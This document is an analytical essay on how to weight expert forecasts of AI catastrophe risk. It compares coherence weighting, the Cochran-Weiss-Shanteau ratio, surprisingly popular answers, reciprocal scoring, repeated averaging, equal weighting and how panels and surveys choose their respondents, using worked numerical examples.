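The method has worked well on questions with known answers. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports that it improved on simple averaging by up to 30%. In the experiments, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) reanalyzed the data with a different measure of error and found that the method reduced error by up to 21.4%. On a statistical puzzle that other researchers had given to 2,858 people, the reduction was up to 38.0%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also found an improvement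 in nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from roughly 16,000 people.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues think coherence helped for different reasons in the two tasks. The puzzle gave people all the figures they needed, so anyone who combined them coherently got the right answer. On the moon landing question, a student who knew the answer would assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one of the two", and would be coherent without trying. Students who were guessing tended to contradict themselves, especially when the related statements were far apart and the students had forgotten their earlier answers.

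Neither reason applies very well to AI catastrophe. Nobody has all the figures, and nobody knows the answer the way people know about Armstrong. General coherence doesn't seem to be enough either, since a student's coherence on the other 59 topics poorly predicted accuracy on the remaining one.

Some people are also coherent for bad reasons. Four participants in the puzzle experiments answered 50% to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but quite wrong, and strict coherence weighting gave them so much influence that it made some large groups less accurate. Someone whose probability of AI catastrophe stays at exactly 0, or at exactly 1, will also get a perfect score, an ι of 0.

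The justification for coherence weighting is neutral, because the rules of probability don't depend on anything about AI. Both sides would probably accept the method before examining its formula closely. But ι measures gaps in absolute terms, and people who give tiny probabilities have little room for large gaps. For example, a concerned person might put the total risk at 20% but give 12% to each of two scenarios that can't both happen, which add up to 1.2 times the total. A skeptic might put the total at 0.1% but give each scenario 0.3%, which add up to six times the total. The concerned person's ι is nevertheless eight times the skeptic's, and with β at 100 the skeptic would get 88% of the weight. Measuring the gaps as ratios would favor the concerned person instead, so an aggregator who knows this can hardly choose a scale without knowing which side it helps.

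### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio

A good doctor gives different diagnoses to patients with different diseases, and the same diagnosis if the same patient's file comes up twice. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau argue that expert judgment requires both abilities, and combine them in a ratio:

CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeated judgments of the same case

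Both quantities are mean squares, a standard statistical measure of spread. Suppose that three experts estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in three scenarios, and do so again a month later without their notes:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild scenario | 9%, 11% | 5%, 15% | 0.9%, 1.1% |
| Middling scenario | 19%, 21% | 15%, 25% | 1.9%, 2.1% |
| Severe scenario | 29%, 31% | 25%, 35% | 2.9%, 3.1% |
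| Variation between scenarios | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Variation on repetition | 2 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 100 | 4 | 100 |

Expert B scores badly for giving such different answers to the same question. Experts A and C get the same score, although A's estimates are ten times C's. Dividing every estimate by ten reduces the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, so the score doesn't measure the general level of risk, which is what the two sides disagree about. An expert who rated the mild scenario as the most dangerous and the severe one as the least dangerous could also score 100.

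The ratio works moderately well in tasks where researchers can check the answers. When twenty college students did hard sums in their heads, their ranking by the ratio had a correlation of 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. For twelve golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68, even though the ratio used only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was. In simulated air traffic control, scores fell when controllers had more planes to manage and rose with training.

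The evidence is less encouraging for judgments of risk. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger of flying in various weather. The three groups' scores on the ratio did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher. Either the ratio failed to detect the pilots' expertise or experience had not given them much, and an aggregator with no other measure couldn't tell which.

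Weiss and Shanteau's reasons for the ratio don't depend on any view of AI, but some people in the debate would have grounds to reject it. A skeptic might answer 0.1% for every scenario because none of the differences between the scenarios seems to matter. Both parts of the ratio would then be zero, so the skeptic would have no score. The same would happen to a pessimist who answered 95% every time. If either is right, discriminating between the scenarios is a mistake.

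### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2004, the behavioral economist Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a method for scoring opinions. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. People score well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and lose points for predicting the shares badly.

Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) 65% say yes and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 35% say no but expect only 25% to agree, because they know the mistake is common. The first part of a person's score is ln(x/y), where x is the share of the group who gave the same answer as that person and y is the average share predicted for that answer. The second part is the sum of x × ln(p/x) over the two answers, where p is the share the person predicted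 for each.

| | People who say yes | People who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 65% | 35% |
| Average predicted share | 84% | 14% |
| Score for the answer | −0.26 | 0.93 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Total | −0.49 | 0.91 |

(Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions, so the averages don't add up to 100%.) The surprisingly popular answer is "No", which is correct, although most people got it wrong. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital expect others to say Philadelphia, while people who think it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement.

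In 2017, Prelec and colleagues tested the rule of choosing the surprisingly popular answer on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Other research has found that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys, which was its original purpose.

An aggregator could ask AI researchers whether the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%, and what share of their colleagues will say that it does. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 20%, then "yes" is surprisingly popular. That might mean the worried researchers know something the others have missed. Or they might have kept quiet for fear of ridicule, so that everyone underestimated their number. Once somebody publishes the survey, researchers who answer the same questions a year later will predict about 40%, so "yes" will no longer be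 surprisingly popular, even if nothing about AI has changed.

A small group's strange belief can also win by being more popular than people expected. Suppose 5% of the people in a survey are convinced that an AI system has already secretly taken over the world. They expect 10% of people to agree with them, and everyone else expects 1%. The average prediction is about 1.5%, so the belief is more than three times as popular as predicted.

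Prelec excludes such cases by assuming that people start with the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. Given that assumption, the method's justification is neutral because it treats all answers alike. But the assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophe. In the 2023 project, the skeptics' and the concerned people's estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred after both groups had read much of the same material.

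### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters work more carefully if they expect to be scored, but forecasts of events in 2100 are difficult to score. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring people on how well they predict the forecasts of others. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully should do the same, because careful study is the best way to predict that team's median.

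The danger is that everyone could agree on an answer that took little or no work. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will do the serious work regardless, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same number, they should do it too.

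Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for being close to the truth, a second for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median errors 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average error. A few people in the lottery group made very large errors, which raised that average, so the group's own median was 0.34 below it. On another measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

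This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people about as well as real outcomes do. It worked as a guide to the truth because the superforecasters were the most accurate group in the experiment (0.87, below). On AI extinction, a person trying to match the tournament's superforecasters should say 0.38%, while one trying to match its domain experts should say 3%. An aggregator who uses the scores as evidence of accuracy must therefore first decide whose opinion is worth predicting.

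The argument that careful people will reach the same number is also much weaker here. Bob and Charlie should predict a high number if Anna is concerned and a low one if she is a skeptic. They gain nothing by working out the risk themselves unless they expect her to work it out the same way.

Reciprocal scoring can discourage people from using what they know. Suppose a forecaster has seen an obscure but important article. If each of the fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. But if the information comes from an AI company's unreleased safety test, and each person has only a 1% chance of hearing about it, the chance that they all miss it is about 60%, and the forecaster would probably score better by ignoring it.

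### The tournament's best predictors of other people

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants who predicted others best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% overall and 0.088% for the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. Among domain experts, the median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity was 12% overall and 3% for the best-scoring fifth.

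A skeptic could argue that people who understand others well probably understand the world well too. Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. Many people also handle small probabilities badly, and the best predictors may have avoided this. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples.

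But the pattern could arise without any difference in judgment. Suppose that everyone simply assumes other people think as they do, and loses points according to the square of the error in percentage points. Someone who puts AI extinction at 0.4% predicts 0.4% for both groups, and has squared errors that add up to about 7. Someone at 0.01% gets about 9. Someone at 20% gets about 674, because 20% is far from both 0.38% and 3%. High estimates would then go with bad scores even if the true risk were 20%. (If the scorer compared ratios instead, the person at 0.01% would do worst, so the size and direction of this effect depend on the scoring scale.)

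Familiarity may also have helped the superforecasters. They had better reciprocal scores than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because experts with good scores also tended to give low estimates. But an expert who thought like a superforecaster would have found superforecasters easier to predict.

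The tournament's short-range results don't support the skeptic's interpretation either. If forecasters with good reciprocal scores gave low estimates because they were better forecasters in general, the most accurate short-range forecasters should have given low estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such pattern. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to lower the estimate from 0.38% to 0.088% based on reciprocal scores.

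The institute says it is testing them as an early sign of reliability. The older proposal *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* was similarly modest, and said any gains might be limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Similarity to other judges

An aggregator can skip the predictions and measure how often each person agrees with the others. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) found that people whose decisions resembled those of others tended to be more accurate. They tested this on yes-or-no decisions, including geopolitical forecasts and diagnoses of breast and skin cancer.

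If people make their errors independently, the reason is simple. Someone who is right with probability p agrees with a colleague who is right with probability q either when both are right or when both are wrong:

P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Measuring expertise by how often a person agrees with colleagues works only if the colleagues are usually right. When colleagues are right 70% of the time, a person who is right 80% of the time agrees with them in 62% of cases, and a person who is right 60% of the time agrees in 54%, so the better judge scores higher. When colleagues are right only 40% of the time, the better judge agrees in 44% of cases and the worse one in 48%, so the worse judge scores higher.

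For many everyday tasks that is a safe assumption. Ranking the twelve golfers by how closely their putts matched the group's average distance had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, higher than the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio's. Comparing people with a crowd also avoids the luck in single outcomes, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out. It is also quick. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that its author needed nine months of formal forecasting to build a convincing record, whereas a crowd's forecast is available at once.

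On AI catastrophe, nobody knows whether the group is usually right, and the method gives extra weight to whichever side the aggregator invited in larger numbers. This happens with both of the lists that came from different defaults about little-known candidates. The first list had 40 concerned people and 80 skeptics, and its equal-weighted average was 6.7%. If each person's weight is proportional to the number of people in the group who share their view, the skeptics' share of the weight rises from two thirds to four fifths, and the average falls to 4.1%. The second list had 20 concerned people and 10 skeptics, and the same rule raises its average from 13.4% to 16.0%.

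Similarity weighting therefore makes the original choice of experts matter more. An aggregator can justify using it only by assuming that most of the people invited are reliable on this question, even though the formula contains nothing specific to AI. Whichever side expected to be in the minority would have good reason to reject the method.

### The ideological Turing test

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of whether people understand the views they reject. He named it after Alan Turing's game, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. In a version for AI risk, a concerned person would answer questions while pretending to be a skeptic. Skeptics would read these answers alongside some from real skeptics and try to pick out the impostor. Skeptics would also take the test, posing as concerned people. Caplan considered the ability to pass a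 sign of objectivity and wisdom.

The judges will wrongly reject some genuine answers, so the pass mark should depend on how often they accept the real skeptics' answers. If they accept 70% of those, an impostor whom 70% of the judges accept has done as well as anyone could expect.

This seems a better test of ignorance than Field's list of technical terms, because each camp decides whether an opponent understands its position, and neither has to accept the other's opinion of what matters. Both camps could agree to the test in advance. The reason for using it is that people should know the case they reject, and that doesn't depend on who is right.

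The test would still select for some things besides understanding. People who dismissed the case for concern after its first step would fail, even if that step was mistaken. Skeptics also have very different reasons for their views, so an impostor who imitated LeCun might not fool readers who agree with Pinker. And the test would need supervision, since a language model can now write a plausible essay for either side.

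The bigger gap is in the evidence for ideological Turing tests. Researchers have often checked coherence and similarity against known answers, but there seems to be no comparable evidence that people who pass these tests judge disputed facts more accurately. Someone might pass because they considered both sides fairly or because they are a good mimic.

The closest thing to a trial on AI risk is probably the 2023 project, in which skeptics and concerned people learned to summarize each other's cases fairly well. Writing a summary that opponents find fair is easier than writing one they mistake for their own, but the result still gives some idea of what to expect. An aggregator who admitted only people who understood the other side would have kept most of both groups and been left with the same disagreement.

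### Two experts with perfect scores

A concerned expert might give AI catastrophe a probability of 20% and its absence 80%, repeat those answers a month later, distinguish sensibly between scenarios, predict her colleagues' estimates exactly, and pass for a member of the opposing camp. A skeptic might do all of this equally well with estimates of catastrophe about 167 times lower in every scenario, so that he gives it 0.12% overall and its absence 99.88%. Coherence weighting, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, reciprocal scoring and the ideological Turing test would all rate the two equally. Similarity weighting could separate them only by how many other people agreed with each, and the truth serum only by how that number compared with what the group had predicted.

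At least one of these two experts is badly wrong about the risk. The tests can't show which, because they measure how a person's answers fit together and how they relate to other people's answers. A false view of AI can pass them as well as a true one. The tests are more useful for finding carelessness. An aggregator has good reason to give less weight to someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely by 2030 than by 2050, whatever that person's overall view of the risk.

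## Letting the experts or a fixed procedure set the weights

An aggregator who has no test that separates two careful experts could let the experts set each other's weights, or adopt a rule that leaves nothing to judgment. People in a field often know which of their colleagues are careful and which repeat what they have heard, and an outsider might need years to find this out. If a rule announced in advance sets the weights, nobody can accuse the aggregator of giving skeptics less weight because their estimates seemed silly.

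### Repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group could reach a single estimate by itself. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, themselves included, according to how far they trust each one. They then replace their credence with the weighted average of everyone's credences:

new pᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ

Here wᵢ₁ is the weight that person i gives to person 1, and p₁ is person 1's current credence. The group repeats this step with the same weights until the credences stop changing. The philosopher Lehrer and the mathematician Wagner developed the procedure into a theory of rational agreement in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*.

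Suppose again that one person represents the concerned group, with an estimate of 20%, and another represents the skeptics, with an estimate of 0.12%. The concerned person gives their own estimate a weight of 0.8 and the skeptic's 0.2. The skeptic gives their own estimate a weight of 0.6 and the concerned person's 0.4.

| Round | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 8.1% |
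| 2 | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Eventually | 13.4% | 13.4% |

The two people now agree on the risk, and the concerned person's original credence has ended up with two thirds of the weight. With only two people, there is a shortcut to that figure. If the concerned person gives the skeptic a weight of a, and the skeptic gives the concerned person a weight of b, the final weight on the concerned person is b / (a + b), which here is 0.4 / 0.6. Other divisions of trust give very different results:

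| Concerned person keeps | Skeptic keeps | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 16.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Each person starts with the same credence in every row, so the answer changes only with how much they trust themselves. In the fifth row, the skeptic refuses to move, and the concerned person gives the skeptic only a fifth of the weight in each round. After enough rounds, the group still adopts the skeptic's figure. If both refuse to move, they stay at 20% and 0.12%.

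Self-trust therefore has the same effect as the aggregator's opinion did before. A concerned participant can give a skeptic little weight because 0.12% looks absurd, the skeptic can do the same to them, and whoever is more stubborn gets more weight. Participants who understand the arithmetic can also deliberately overstate their self-trust. The aggregator could ask them to judge each other without relying on their views about AI, as Independence requires, but couldn't check whether they had.

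### Objections and defenses

Lehrer and Wagner argue that people who respect each other's judgment must average their opinions to be consistent, because "refusing to aggregate is equivalent to assigning everyone else a weight of zero". This is persuasive only to someone who already thinks averaging is the right way to take other people's opinions into account. A skeptic could respect a concerned colleague and respond by rereading the evidence or using Bayes' rule.

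In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, Martini and Sprenger (2015) review the main criticisms. One is that respect doesn't require people to take an ordinary average, which is very sensitive to extreme opinions. If the two people in the first example used geometric averages with the same weights, they would settle at about 3.6% instead of 13.4%.

Repeating the procedure is also hard to justify. In the second round, the skeptic goes from 8.1% to 11.3% without learning anything about AI. The skeptic learns only that the concerned person has come down to 16.0%, which the skeptic could have worked out from the weights.

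Lehrer and Wagner have two replies. The first is that the disagreement left after one round is the same kind as the disagreement before it, so stopping there would be as dogmatic as never starting. Wagner compares the rounds to an exchange of anonymous position papers. This comparison makes the formula look better than it is, because a position paper may contain a reason the reader hadn't considered, while the formula changes people's opinions whether or not anyone has offered a reason.

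The second reply is that later rounds bring in different kinds of expertise. The first set of weights reflects how well people know the subject, the second how well they recognize others who know it, and so on. Someone who knows little about AI may still be good at telling which researchers are careful. But Martini and Sprenger point out that the mathematics also requires fourth-, fifth- and sixth-order expertise, and nobody could sensibly give these as much importance as the first two.

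Averaging also has a deeper conflict with Bayesian reasoning, which *Reaching a consensus* (Bradley 2007) helped to bring out. An average can never exceed the highest credence in the group, but the evidence sometimes justifies a higher one. Suppose two experts both started at 5%, and each then saw independent evidence that raised their credence to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who starts at 5% and learns both credences should apply that factor twice, which gives 54%. If the two experts had seen the same evidence, the answer would be 20%. Averaging gives 20% in both cases because it ignores how the experts' opinions are related.

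Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, defends averaging in the simplest case, where one person consults one peer about one claim, by showing that a Bayesian can reach the same result. Under certain assumptions, the peer's weight then equals the probability that the peer endorses the claim if it is true, minus the probability that the peer endorses it if it is false. A peer who would call the risk high 70% of the time when it was high, and 40% of the time when it was low, should get a weight of 0.3. This gives the weights a meaning beyond esteem and suggests measuring them on questions with known answers.

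Romeijn's result requires that, before hearing the peer's credence, the person expects it to equal their own on average. The two camps don't meet this condition. A concerned researcher at 20% who is about to consult a known skeptic expects a figure far below 20%, so averaging would not be the Bayesian response. *Testimony as evidence* also defends averaging against some of Bradley's objections, but only by giving the weights what it calls an "extremely nuanced interpretation".

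Even a sound formula would require people to judge each other's expertise well. Martini and Sprenger cite studies that found a substantial gap between actual and perceived expertise. They also cite more encouraging studies, in which groups working on puzzles such as the code-breaking game Mastermind gave their better members more influence and did about as well as their best member. But a Mastermind player can show the others that a solution works, and neither camp can show that its estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is right.

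Martini and Sprenger think respect-based models suit questions of preference better than questions of fact. If four friends are choosing a restaurant and one keeps insisting on Thai food, her persistence shows how much she cares, which is a good reason for the others to give way. A skeptic's insistence on 0.12% is not similar evidence that AI is safe.

### Equal weighting

The simplest fixed rule gives everyone the same weight. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong recommended "equal weights unless you have strong evidence to support unequal weighting of forecasts", citing a 1989 review by Robert Clemen that found equal weighting accurate for many kinds of forecast. Armstrong added that the studies Clemen reviewed did not use domain knowledge, which is the usual reason for preferring some forecasters to others. But equal weighting did fairly well even in Cooke's expert studies, where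 the best guesses it produced had errors only about 13% larger than those from performance weighting.

A model by Dominik Klein and Jan Sprenger, which Martini and Sprenger describe, helps explain why a plain average is hard to beat. Imagine two experts whose errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The better one has an average squared error of 1 and the worse one has an average squared error of 4. The error of their combined estimate depends on the weights:

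| Weight on the better expert | Weight on the worse expert | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.60 |

The top row shows the best possible result, which improves on equal weights by 0.45. Giving the same weights to the wrong experts does worse than equal weights by 1.35, so an aggregator must pick the better expert more than three times in four for the 0.8 and 0.2 split to beat equal weights on average. With a split of 0.6 and 0.4, the aggregator needs to be right only about 58% of the time, so a small departure from equal weights requires much less evidence than a large one. Klein and Sprenger prove more generally that any weights between the equal ones and the best ones beat equal weights.

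Averaging works because opposite errors cancel out, but fewer cancel when people make the same errors. If a hundred members of one camp took their opinion from the same few books, equal weighting would still count that opinion a hundred times.

The aggregator also has to decide which credences to average, and the choice can change the result even when every person has the same weight. In the earlier invented example, the two groups put fast progress at 80% and 30%, harmful goals at 50% and 4%, and a failed response at 50% and 10%. Multiplying each group's steps gives conclusions of 20% and 0.12%, which average 10.1%. Averaging each step first gives 55%, 27% and 30%, which multiply to only 4.5%.

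Voting has a similar problem. Martini and Sprenger describe three people voting on a claim, on whether it implies a second claim, and on the second claim. Alice accepts all three, Bob accepts only the first claim, and Carol accepts only the implication. Each of them is consistent, but the majority accepts the first claim and the implication while rejecting the second claim, which follows from them.

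### The invitation list as a set of weights

Under equal weighting, whoever chooses the panel still sets how much weight each group gets, although the formula no longer shows it. If each of forty panelists gives the median estimate of either the skeptics or the concerned group, replacing one skeptic with one concerned person raises the average by half a percentage point, which is about four times the skeptics' median.

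Taking the median instead of the average doesn't remove the problem. A panel of 21 skeptics and 19 concerned people has a median of 0.12%, and a panel with those numbers reversed has a median of 20%. Real opinions are more spread out, so the jump would be smaller, but a few invitations could still shift the median a lot when a panel is closely divided.

### How official panels choose their members

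Governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 started the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the first full edition, in January 2025, thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and about a hundred experts contributed in all. A government can choose a nominee for reasons that have little to do with the person's judgment about AI. A skeptic could also object that Bengio is one of the best-known researchers concerned about AI risk.

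That objection would be more serious if the report had averaged its contributors' credences. Instead, it says that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but grave enough to deserve attention. It doesn't say how many experts hold each view.

The United Nations used a more elaborate process to choose members for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the forty members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own technology office. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that those on the list had globally recognized expertise in AI (Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026)). The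 list also had to balance regions and genders. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominations from the United States, two from Germany, and one each from countries such as Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

The General Assembly appointed all forty members in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports an objection that the panel overreaches its mandate. That objection concerns what the panel may do, so it gives no reason to think the members are too worried or too relaxed about AI.

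None of the UN's stated criteria depends on a view about AI catastrophe, so they are neutral in justification. They also put almost no limit on the panel's balance of opinion. If only a tenth of the candidates had been concerned and another tenth skeptical, each camp would have had about 260 people, enough to fill the panel more than six times. Geography could affect the balance unintentionally, because researchers with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk in the 2023 survey. However, the panel's job is to summarize existing research in an annual report, and it doesn't have to produce a probability.

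### How surveys choose their respondents

Surveys leave less to the organizers' discretion if they contact everyone who meets a public rule. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from five leading conferences and one leading journal. Anyone can check the rule, and the organizers cannot quietly leave out a particular critic. But the rule still sets weights, since it gives a student with one paper as much influence as a Turing Award winner and none to a philosopher or superforecaster who has never published in those venues.

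The number of venues seems to have made little difference. The 2022 survey covered two of the six venues, and the median estimate for human extinction or something similar was 5% on most versions of the question in both years. This is good evidence about researchers who publish on machine learning, but we can't infer from it what the median would be if other professions were included.

AI Impacts also responds to critics who say that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. Grace accepts that individual answers are unreliable, but thinks they are worth having for two reasons. First, the survey disproves the earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The first reason seems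 stronger, because showing that many researchers are worried doesn't require assuming that they are right.

Other people objected to the survey's subject. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why. Only twelve answered, and two of them said they expected such research to have bad effects, including drawing attention away from present risks and toward long-term ones.

Grace is more critical of a rival survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. It had 53% more respondents than hers, but only 4% of the people they contacted replied. She complains that they selected the population themselves without making their method transparent, and that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace has an interest in the comparison, but if the selection method is undisclosed, readers can't see whom the survey left out.

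A survey can also recruit people who work on the risks of AI, whether or not they build it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the 2026 Delphi study, lists risk managers from large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers among its 272 experts. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A skeptic might say that people who manage risks tend to overestimate them, but they may also know more about them than the average author of a machine-learning paper.

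These figures are not comparable with the 5% from the survey of researchers. In the MIT study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The study also reports means, while the survey reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 95%, the mean is 10.4% and the median is 1%. An organizer who chooses the mean therefore gives the most worried respondents more influence without changing the list of experts.

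### Recruiting fixed numbers from each side

An organizer can prevent either camp from packing a panel by reserving half the places for each, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they recruited eleven concerned people and eleven skeptics. A quota guarantees that each side's arguments will meet informed opposition. That is a reason to use one whichever side is right, and a camp that expected to be outnumbered would probably welcome it.

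An organizer who uses a quota to seat equal numbers of concerned and skeptical experts can't treat the panel's average as an estimate of the risk. With equal numbers at 20% and 0.12%, the average is 10.1% because of the quota. The quota is designed to keep the two views balanced, so the average would still be 10.1% even if new evidence persuaded half the world's skeptics to become concerned. The organizer would fill the skeptics' places from the other half.

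The organizer must also decide how many sides there are. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for people above 10% and people below 1%, which left out anyone at 5%, the median among AI researchers. Adding an equally large third group at 5% would lower the average to 8.4%. Adding a group who considered catastrophe almost certain would raise the average well above 10.1%, and they could argue they deserved places as much as the skeptics. Quotas are better for finding out why people disagree, which was that project's purpose, than for producing a number.

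### Publishing several sets of weights

An aggregator can also publish the result under each set of weights instead of choosing one set. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) discusses a related approach that represents a group's opinion as a range. If one person thinks a claim is 20% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely, the group's opinion might be the whole range from 20% to 40%. For the two groups in the AI debate, the range would be 0.12% to 20%.

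Reporting a range avoids hiding a disagreement inside a single number, but a range that wide may not help someone who has to act. It also gives a lot of influence to one person with an extreme estimate. Adding someone at 90% would stretch the range to between 0.12% and 90%, and adding any number of people with moderate estimates would not narrow it.

The aggregator can make the result more useful by working backward from the decision. Suppose that a government would adopt some costly safety measure if the risk were above a certain threshold. The aggregator can then report how much weight the concerned group would need for the average to reach it:

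| Threshold for acting | Weight the concerned group needs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 75% |

A government with a threshold of 2% may not have to settle the dispute, since it should act unless it gives the concerned group less than about a tenth of the weight. At a threshold of 10%, the decision depends on which group the government trusts more, and the table doesn't show which group deserves more trust.

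Reporting several results can also mislead as easily as reporting one. An aggregator who gives the concerned group 50%, 70% and 90% of the weight will report estimates of 10.1%, 14.0% and 18.0%. Another who gives that group 1%, 5% and 10% will report 0.3%, 1.1% and 2.1%. Both can say that their conclusion holds under three different sets of weights. Publishing the formula and the two medians would let readers choose their own weight, but they might base it on which group's estimate seems less absurd.

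## The case that no one can be certified as an expert on this question

Readers who choose their own weights still need to know who understands AI catastrophe, and there may be no way to show them. In the strongest case for this view, somebody may judge the risk very well, but people who disagree about the risk couldn't agree on who that is.

### Cognitive islands

We can often recognize experts without knowing their field. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing at a target. Few of us can check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so we have reason to trust the profession and the licenses it grants. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), the philosopher Nguyen calls a field obvious if it has a test whose results an average adult can read, and subtle if it has none. Number theory is probably subtle, because most people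 can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

Outsiders can sometimes judge a field they can't assess directly by looking at the results of another field that relies on it. Most of us can't assess particle physics, but we can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Once outsiders trust the field as a whole, they also have some reason to trust its rankings of its own members.

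A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one, so only an expert can recognize another expert. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. An immoral person wouldn't recognize good moral advice, and no testable field seems to depend on the verdicts of jazz critics. Some fields are only partly isolated. Nguyen suggests calling a field a "cognitive swamp" if outsiders can check it only with great difficulty, as with high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

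### The credentials problem and the agreement problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts are useless as advisers even if they exist. Only an expert could recognize one, and experts don't need the advice, so the people who do need it can't tell whom to ask. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. The same reasoning would apply to every cognitive island, meaning a field in which only experts can recognize other experts.

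Nguyen replies that Cholbi divides people into complete novices and complete experts, when most of us are partial experts. You might reach the same moral conclusions as a friend but take a month where she takes a moment, so you can defer to her in an emergency. If you know that you misjudge racial matters, you can ask a friend whose judgment you have found good on other moral questions. Similarly, a security specialist who knows little about how training shapes an AI system could ask a colleague whose judgment on security is sound. Nguyen concedes that a complete novice is still helpless in a domain where it takes expertise to recognize experts.

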